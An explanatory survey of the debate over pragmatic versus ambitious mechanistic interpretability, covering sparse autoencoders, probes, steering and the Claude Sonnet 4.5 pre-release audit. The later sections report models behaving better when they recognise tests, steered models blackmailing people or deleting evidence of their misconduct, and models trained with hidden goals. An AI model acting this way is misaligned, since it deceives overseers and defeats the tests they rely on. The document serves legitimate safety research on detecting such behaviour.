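# Pragmatic versus ambitious mechanistic interpretability: the debate since 2025

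## Reverse-engineering a network, and what sparse autoencoders were meant to do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal workings to explain its behaviour. Developers design the training process, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field as of the end of 2024, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that result. This is a worry for AI safety because a model might behave well in every test and still have aims or abilities that only an inspection of its internals would reveal.

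Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how fully they should try to understand neural networks. Ambitious interpretability is the attempt to give a complete or nearly complete account of how a network computes its outputs. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers pick a safety problem, use whatever method solves it, and measure success on a concrete task. The dispute grew largely out of one technique, the sparse autoencoder. By the end of 2024 it was the most popular tool for reverse-engineering networks, but in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on it.

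### Activations, algorithms and one circuit

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, this list has 768 entries. Researchers have complete access to these numbers. As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. But the numbers don't come with labels that explain what they mean.

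*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes the ambitious goal as fully understanding how neural networks work. Researchers who pursue this goal treat the weights as something like a compiled computer program, containing an algorithm that they try to recover in a form people can read. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. They warn against guessing the algorithm from how a human would do the task. One small network learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

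In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made what was then, to their knowledge, the largest attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model. They gave GPT-2 small sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. One simple way to find the right name is to list all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

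The researchers looked for that procedure among GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one token's position to another's. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for "Mary" fell. Working backwards from the output in this way, they identified a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to produce a particular behaviour. The circuit had 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

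To test the explanation, the team replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average, and the model kept 87 per cent of its preference for the right name. They also used the explanation to make a prediction. If the circuit works by detecting duplicates, a sentence that mentions both names twice should confuse the model. Its error rate rose from under 1 per cent to 23 per cent on such sentences, though the researchers concede that someone could have found them without the circuit.

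Other results were less encouraging. Knocking out all the heads that copy the name reduced the preference by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. The team also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. It found gaps as large as 87 per cent of the original preference, so the circuit was incomplete. The team could not explain why the heads that suppress "John" attend where they do. It also left the MLP layers intact and unexplained, although they do much of the network's computation between the attention layers and the model cannot do the task without them.

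So the explanation of a three-line algorithm in a small, old model consisted of 26 whole attention heads, each with 64 channels whose contents nobody had spelled out. Part of the problem was using attention heads as the units of analysis. Engineers chose them when designing the architecture, and nothing guarantees that each head does a single understandable thing.

### Superposition

The same goes for neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active tells a reader very little.

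The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that the network represents more concepts (usually called "features" in the literature) than its activations have dimensions. Networks often represent a concept as a direction, and the concept's strength is how far the activation points that way. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, because each active concept looks like a faint trace of others. The interference is small if most concepts are absent from most text.

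Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in networks small enough to understand. They trained a network to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. It is "very unclear", in the researchers' words, how far this carries over to large models.

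If concepts lie along directions that don't line up with individual neurons, each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. Bricken and colleagues tried training networks without superposition, but the neurons still mixed unrelated concepts. The remaining option was to take an ordinary network and work out the directions afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

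A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. An entry in the dictionary is a latent. Given an activation x, the first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes how active each latent is:

f = σ(W_e x + b_e)

W_e is a matrix with one row for each latent and b_e is a list of offsets. The function σ is usually the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The second half, the decoder, then rebuilds the activation:

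x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one latent, and b_d is another list of offsets. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large set of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the total activity of the latents. Training uses no human labels.

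Suppose an autoencoder has two dimensions and three latents, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The rows of W_e are those same directions, each offset in b_e is −0.2, and b_d is zero. For the activation x = (2, 0.1), the encoder computes 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for the first latent, 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for the second and −1.28 − 0.2 = −1.48 for the third. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so f = (1.8, 0, 0) and x̂ = (1.8, 0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.9, so the loss is 0.95.

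Without the offsets, the SAE would have used two latents, f = (2, 0.1, 0), and rebuilt x exactly. Its penalty would then be 1.05, so the sparser, less accurate answer scores better. With λ = 0.1, the exact answer scores better, at 0.21 against 0.23. The sparsity of the description therefore depends on λ, which the researcher picks.

The same example shows how three concepts can share two dimensions. An activation of (−1.2, −1.6), which is the third direction at strength 2, switches on only the third latent. But if the first and third concepts occur together, each at strength 2, the activation is (0.8, −1.6) and the encoder outputs only 0.6 for each, because the two directions partly cancel. The method works only if such concepts rarely occur together.

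The method worked well enough to cause excitement. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer model and found many latents, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and no single neuron behaved similarly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as in text, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

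### True concepts and enumerative safety

Readable latents are useful in themselves, but the larger hope was that they were the model's own concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assume that each activation is a sum of a few "ground truth" directions, and they want a dictionary that contains a close match for every one. There was some reason to think this possible. On artificial data, where researchers know the true directions, a loss of this kind can recover them. And when Bricken and colleagues trained a second model from a different random start, its SAE also had an Arabic latent, whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the first. But a latent that turns up in two models might reflect the text that both were trained on, and Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether models are fundamentally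 made of such concepts or whether the concepts are only a convenient description.

Safety researchers cared about the difference because of a plan known as enumerative safety, which was to list every concept in a model and check the list for dangerous ones. Elhage and colleagues wanted reason to be confident that a model would never, for instance, deliberately deceive anyone. Behavioural tests cannot provide that, since they cover only the situations somebody thought to test. A full list of a model's concepts would be a step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit do not exist in it, and it might expose problems nobody had anticipated.

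The plan requires a complete list, but in practice the list was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, yet the largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. The paper estimated that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working latents. It also reported latents related to deception, power-seeking and insecure code, but cautioned that none had been shown to be useful for safety. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* had already raised more basic doubts in 2023. It called enumerative safety doomed because a concept is not dangerous by itself (a model that represents guns may only be able to recognise them), and argued that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it.

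### Measuring progress

Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare a dictionary with, so researchers instead measured progress using the two terms of the loss, reconstruction error and sparsity. They considered one SAE better than another if it had a smaller reconstruction error with the same number of active latents per token. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

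Such a figure is hard to interpret. The missing 35 per cent could be noise, or it could include exactly what a safety researcher is looking for. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, substituted its reconstructions for the real activations, and measured how much worse GPT-4 became at predicting text. The SAE scored 98.2 per cent on the customary scale, where zero means wiping out the activations. But with the substitution, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. The SAE's score was so high because wiping out the activations does so much harm that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

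A lower reconstruction error is not always better. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely large dictionary could assign a latent to every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active latent, but it would explain nothing. Real dictionaries show a milder form of this problem as they grow. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. It is not obvious which of the three, if any, matches the model's own concept. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single satisfactory measure of quality and not found one, so they relied partly on reading the latents and judging whether they made sense.

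### Linear probes and steering vectors

Two older and much simpler tools also treat concepts as directions. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a concept in activations. Its usual form is

p = sigmoid(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a learned direction, b is a learned offset, and the sigmoid function squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To build a probe for harmful requests, a researcher collects harmful and harmless prompts, records the activations, and fits w and b. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activation. It does not show that the model uses it.

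A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from activations to strengthen or weaken a concept:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the direction and α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the concept. One can compute v by subtracting activations without the concept from activations with it. Every column of an SAE's W_d is also a candidate for v. Templeton and colleagues steered in nearly this way when they fixed the latent for insecure code at five times its highest observed value, and Claude wrote a program with a memory bug that it normally avoids.

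Probes and difference vectors take little compute, but someone must first name the concept and collect examples of it. SAEs require neither step, so they seemed suited to finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. When the concept is already known, all three methods can be used, and probes and difference vectors are the natural baseline that SAEs must beat to show that they add something.

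## The March 2025 test of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into SAEs and had released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. By early 2025 the team wanted to know whether this effort was justified. A group of its members, including Smith, Rajamanoharan and the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The group looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs with a well-made baseline on that task.

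### The prediction and the task

The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's prompt. A detector can fail by relying on a spurious correlation, a cue that goes with the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A linear probe puts a weight on every number in the activation, so it can pick up many faint cues of this kind, while a probe that uses only a few latents can pick up far fewer. If latents match the model's own concepts, the few that best separate harmful from harmless prompts should represent concepts like danger or violence, which carry over to new prompts. The team therefore expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data, but thought the latents might do better out of distribution, meaning on test data that differ in kind from the training data.

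The team labelled each prompt by what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model refused. For training, it took harmful and harmless prompts from two public collections and disguised some of them. It wrapped some harmful requests in text designed to get past a model's safety training, and made some harmful-looking prompts harmless by adding instructions, such as asking only for a word count. The out-of-distribution prompts came from other collections, including one of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and used disguises that were not in the training data. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for out-of-distribution testing. The probes used the activations at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which has nine billion weights.

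### The result

The team scored each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation data, and about 0.999 on out-of-distribution data.

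Single latents did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes on small sets of latents, up to about 20, became nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost accuracy on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what was predicted.

These SAEs had learned from general text, so they might have missed concepts that matter mainly in conversations. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe, and training new ones on chat data from scratch worked about as well. The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the real activations. This lowered performance by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts. Out of distribution, it lowered performance by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones, so the reconstructions had lost information that mattered most for unfamiliar prompts.

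One limitation of the test is that the baseline scored 0.999, which left an SAE no room to do noticeably better. But the SAE did worse, and the team had said that coming close would have counted in its favour.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks. The team looked at the data and found that the harmless collection contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. It removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe outperformed the SAEs, but it also benefited from this cleaning, so its score was partly due to them.

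Smith and colleagues offered several explanations for the failure:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. In that case even a perfect SAE would do badly with a few latents.
- The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts poorly.
- The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions altogether.
- Spurious cues may have latents of their own, so that a probe on a few latents has no reason to prefer the real signal.

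They guessed that the result had more than one cause. Better training could fix a poor or incomplete dictionary, but if harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, SAEs are the wrong method for detecting it. In hindsight, they were no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

### Probing on more datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification datasets, which reduced the risk of basing conclusions on one badly chosen task. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. They tested whether adding SAE probes helps a practitioner who already has five ordinary classification methods. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with SAE probes among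 the options and once without.

With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which a few meaningful latents should help: very little data, a rare class, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of them. In one failure, a latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 after the researchers translated them into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

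Some of the SAE probes' apparent wins disappeared when the researchers improved the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token won 2.2 per cent of the time. Probes that used every token in the prompt won 19.6 per cent of the time against baselines that read only the last one, but only 8.7 per cent against a baseline that also used every token. Similarly, the researchers used one latent to find mislabelled sentences in a well-known grammar dataset, but an ordinary probe found them too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels add that the latents made such discoveries considerably easier in practice.

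In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known concepts and tested classifiers on concept combinations that were absent from training. An older algorithm that works out the active concepts afresh for each activation was about 97 per cent accurate when it used the true dictionary. The SAEs' dictionaries pointed in substantially wrong directions, and using the same algorithm with them did not fix the problem. This favours the explanations that attribute SAEs' poorer performance to the learned dictionary.

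In the same experiments, a linear probe did worse than an older method of learning the dictionary on the new combinations when there were up to 500 concepts, scoring 83 per cent against 92. The older method fell behind when there were many more concepts. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the averages over eight datasets were 95.79 per cent for the older method, 95.62 for the linear probe and 94.63 for the SAE. None of these datasets tests new combinations, so it is unclear how often linear probes fail in this way on real text.

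### Did labels give the probe an unfair advantage?

A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the comparison was unfair. A linear probe learns from labels, so with clean data it should find a direction close to the best one for the labeled concept. An SAE learns without labels, and its latents contain strictly less information than the activations. The SAE may also have found a concept that the model uses but that differs slightly from the researchers' concept. The reader called this other concept "schmarmful" intent, and thought a better test would be to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

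The comparison was less lopsided than this suggests. The SAE probes also used the labels, both to choose latents and to weight them, and the team had looked for an SAE advantage out of distribution because it expected the linear probe to win elsewhere. Still, the objection is fair if the purpose of SAEs is to describe the model, because the experiment doesn't rule out that the latents were faithful to Gemma's own concepts. In the discussion under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, one participant accepted that this could be true of SAEs in general, but replied that it makes them substantially less useful for practical tasks. For example, a safety team that needs to detect harmful intent can't rely on a latent for a similar concept.

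### Steering and unlearning

SAEs had also attracted interest as a way to change a model's behavior. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so the SAEs had a latent for every concept. Another language model generated 144 training examples per concept for the methods that needed them.

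For steering, a language model graded each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read fluently (F). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A response with grades of 2, 1 and 1 scores 1.2, while a zero on any grade makes the score zero. This penalises steering so strong that the model writes only about the concept. The averages were as follows.

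| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked far better than any of the methods in the table that add a direction to its activations. Among those methods, the SAE did worse than the difference of averages but better than the linear probe's direction, so the probe's advantage over the SAE does not extend to steering. Much of the SAE's weakness in detection came from the latent descriptions, since choosing the latent with labelled examples instead raised its score from 0.695 to 0.917. But the latents chosen this way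 steered no better.

Later work explains part of this. According to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), the latents that respond to a concept in the input are often not the ones that produce it in the output, and choosing latents by their effect on the output makes steering significantly more effective. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and ranked them by how well a language model could describe their latents and by how well the SAEs steered. The two rankings were only weakly correlated (about 0.30). When the researchers kept only the latents with the largest effect on the model's next token, the correlation vanished.

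Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) present *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They matched SAE latents to the tags users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored close to LoRA but below prompting. So AxBench understated what SAEs can do, but the new method needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones, possibly because the new labels are simpler, and this may account for some of the SAEs' gain.

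The evidence on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model, came from Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They selected latents that were active on hazardous biology texts but rarely on ordinary ones, and set them to a negative value whenever they activated. Setting them to zero had no useful effect. They then asked Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions that it had originally answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options. The SAE method removed about as much knowledge as an existing fine-tuning method. It did more harm to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, but seemed to do less harm to its prediction of ordinary web text. They concluded that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve greatly for the approach to compete.

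### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues called their own result disheartening but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction. They changed direction because the results on probing, steering and unlearning agreed with it, and because the few successes against proper baselines seemed niche, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in code. Not all of this evidence was independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan also co-wrote the study of 113 datasets, and Arthur Conmy, another team member, co-wrote the unlearning paper. AxBench came from a separate group, mostly at Stanford.

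The team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment". It turned to studying how models differ from one another, as well as models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It thought SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. But it did not claim that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. It kept them as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on their main flaws. It advised researchers still working on SAEs to spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on understanding why SAEs fail at practical tasks.

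Nanda distinguished three original hopes for SAEs: that they would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and break an activation down completely. He said that the team had tested the last two. The experiments left the first largely untested, and he considered it still promising.

### Marks's reply and the SHIFT example

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed even that. He thought that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, its latents might not make better probes. The team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect that they would.

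He also thought some of the results had wider implications than the team had drawn. If a method that involves no interpretability beats SAEs at a task, that task has less need for interpretability of any kind. He counted linear probes as such a method when researchers use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction they find. Conmy replied that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general.

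Marks did not give up on the field after this, because he attributed only about 35 per cent of its value to discovering unexpected problems. He thought most of its value lay in overseeing a model's thinking when no dataset can isolate the part one cares about. Suppose a model gives answers that its users believe to be correct. It might be reporting its own beliefs or telling users what they already think. As long as its beliefs match theirs, examples of its answers can't show which it is doing, so a probe has no labels to learn from.

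His example of how interpretability could help was SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their biographies, using data in which profession and gender always went together. The classifier could label those biographies correctly by relying on gender alone. The researchers found the latents that influenced its decisions, examined what each one responded to, and switched off those related to gender. The classifier then worked better on biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated, even though the researchers had used no labelled data that separated the two.

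*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that this task is too simple to validate the method. It reports that a classifier trained on the biographies with the gendered words deleted reached 92.7 per cent accuracy on the unbiased data in one run, compared with 89 per cent for a probe trained on unbiased data. Deleting the words requires knowing about the gender bias beforehand, but the bias in this task was already known.

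Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones. He maintained that almost no other technique could attempt the general problem. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice if developers put the same effort into creating data instead of interpretability. Deletion works for the biographies because gender appears in particular words, such as "she". No such list of words separates what a model believes from what it thinks its users want to hear, so success on the biographies, by either method, is weak evidence about that case, which is the one Marks cares about most.

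## The DeepMind team's case for pragmatic interpretability, December 2025

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted on 1 December 2025, the Google DeepMind team extended the March decision about SAEs to all its research. The team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and now chose problems it expected to matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. It urged other interpretability researchers to do the same. Nanda had already argued, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that interpretability should be one safeguard among several, and that its problems looked no easier to solve than those of black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs.

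### Why the team changed course

This is partly because models had become more interesting to study. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, had been a theoretical worry for years, but before 2025 researchers had seen only minor signs of it. By late 2025 they could study it in commercial models. They had also become better at making "model organisms", models they deliberately give a particular flaw so they can check whether a method finds it.

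The team was also disappointed with ambitious work, including its own. It credits the field with real discoveries, such as evidence that models plan ahead, but thinks these came from a very incomplete understanding of the models. The obstacles to a complete understanding remained. SAEs still reconstruct activations with significant error, which is probably more than noise because larger dictionaries find new concepts in what smaller ones left out. Because of self-repair, like that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, removing a component does not cleanly show what it did.

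Models that reason at length are also harder to interpret, as Google DeepMind explains in a companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* A model with about 50 layers can perform roughly 100 sequential steps of computation before it outputs a token. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, reading them back as it goes, the number rises to about 100,000. A circuit analysis like the one of GPT-2 small treats the text so far as fixed and explains the next token. But a reasoning model may just copy its final answer from its reasoning, and the step that mattered could have come hundreds of tokens earlier, when it wrote "Wait" and dropped a wrong approach. Researchers can change that word and let the model continue, but it picks tokens partly at random, so the new text will probably be quite different from the original.

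None of this shows that complete reverse-engineering is impossible, and the team, which calls it "one bet among several", does not want it to stop. But the team thinks the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on, would probably do more good by starting from a safety problem. That depends on how many people already do each kind of work. The team's impression is that most of the field prefers curiosity-driven basic science, but it finds it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. It also wants people to judge ambitious work by what it makes possible on real tasks rather than by reconstruction error.

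The team's two main premises are that the purpose of the research is to make AGI go well and that the research should pay off within about ten years. The team thinks either premise alone justifies part of its approach. The ten-year limit is based only partly on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Even if AGI is 20 years away, the team expects research to advance faster when it is frequently checked against reality. It also thinks AGI within two to five years is likely enough to justify giving extra weight to work that would be ready by then.

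### From a North Star to a proxy task

A focused project begins with a theory of change, an account of how the work would help. For example, developers need to know how a future model will behave before they release it. The researchers use this to derive a North Star, the team's name for the goal a project is meant to advance. In this case, the goal could be to stop models from acting differently when tested. They can't try this on models that don't exist yet, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models meant to track progress towards the North Star. They might take a current model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and try to remove the effect. They then ask whether success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. If it wouldn't, they need a different proxy task.

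The DeepMind team starts a task with the simplest methods, a rule it calls method minimalism. These methods include changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, using linear probes or steering vectors, and "prefilling", which means forcing the model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is". The researchers develop something more complicated only if these methods fail.

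Much of this advice comes from the team's experience with SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, Nanda (2025) recalled learning little in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving SAEs' reconstruction scores. The team learned more from proxy tasks. They showed that simpler methods could beat SAEs, but also that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations when nobody knows what is going on in a model.

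Projects driven by curiosity follow a looser procedure. Researchers pick a setting that resembles future systems in some important way, explore it freely for a fixed period, and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. The team aims to keep the exploration to two weeks but accepts that some projects need longer. If researchers make a real effort and still find no task, the team advises moving on or extending the period once.

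In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. To test this, the researchers let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

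A proxy task can also test understanding directly. Marks and other researchers ran an auditing game in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and another group tried to discover it. The second group had to find out something true about the model to win, and the first group could check the answer. The DeepMind team admits that the game was far from a perfect proxy. The second group had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated document search. It is unclear whether those solutions would work on a goal that nobody had deliberately trained into the model.

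Even a single prediction can be used as a test. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether the model refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make it comply. The team asks that such tests not depend on concepts from interpretability itself. It considers "this latent seems to represent evaluation awareness" weaker evidence than "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often".

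The team concedes that much of this work is not mechanistic interpretability. The team's work now includes steering, which uses a model's internals without necessarily explaining anything, and reading a model's reasoning, which can explain the model's behaviour without examining its internals.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example came from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's group examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. According to the DeepMind team, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent, because the model recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. When Lindsey's group subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

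Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report that accompanied the model, supports most of this but is more cautious. The 0 per cent comes from 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. To make one of the vectors, the researchers took the model's activation on the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted its activation on the last token of "The following is a real scenario". They then steered in the opposite direction at every token:

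x′ = x − α(a_fictional − a_real)

The researchers tried four vectors of this kind and ten SAE latents, including one for fake or suspicious content. All fourteen made the model mention testing less often. Most left the rate of misaligned actions at zero or raised it to between 1 and 5 per cent, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 per cent. The 8 per cent in the DeepMind account is therefore the largest effect of the fourteen, and amounts to eight or nine scenarios.

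The researchers repeated the experiment on two other tests, with weaker results.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions testing | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, highest with steering | Earlier model, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

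The DeepMind team wrote that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness, not alignment. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained only part of the improvement over earlier models. The research sabotage figures support Anthropic's reading, since even the steered model misbehaved far less than Sonnet 4. But steering may not have removed all of the model's awareness, so the low rates don't prove that the rest of the improvement was genuine.

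The increase could be misleading if the vectors carried something besides evaluation awareness. If a vector mixed "this is a test" with "behave ethically", subtracting it would make the model less ethical even if believing it was being tested had never affected its behaviour. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it unlikely because the prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour, and the DeepMind team agreed. Steering against ten random latents produced no misaligned actions, which is evidence that disturbing the model is not enough by itself to cause them. But the researchers matched the strength of the random latents only to that of the other latents, so this control is weaker evidence about the vectors made from pairs of prompts.

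The same difference in strength makes the experiment a poor comparison of SAEs and simple vectors. The researchers had set the strengths by trial and error and were not trying to find out which method was better. In a second experiment, in which another model probed Sonnet 4.5 over long conversations, they singled out the fictional-versus-real vector and the SAE latent for fake or suspicious content as directions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour. So SAEs did not clearly lose, but they showed no clear advantage either, which is disappointing after so much work on them. They also helped the researchers find the problem. When the researchers compared the finished model with an earlier version, latents for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity on the tests had grown most during training.

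Researchers can check for the confound using model organisms. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes training models to act differently in tests. Researchers then know in advance how the model behaves when it believes it is not being tested, and can see whether steering restores that behaviour. Anthropic used the same kind of steering when it assessed its commercial model Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, although this had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

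### Lindsey's way of working

The Sonnet work began with a question rather than a proxy task. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that his group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more. He finds objective tasks useful for validating a result at the end but not very helpful for guiding the search, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

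He has a good reason in this case. Many vectors stop the model from mentioning tests without changing how often it blackmails, so a search for the vector that best suppresses those mentions would not have found the ones that do. Searching for the vector that causes the most blackmail would have been worse, because the purpose was to measure the model's true rate of misbehaviour.

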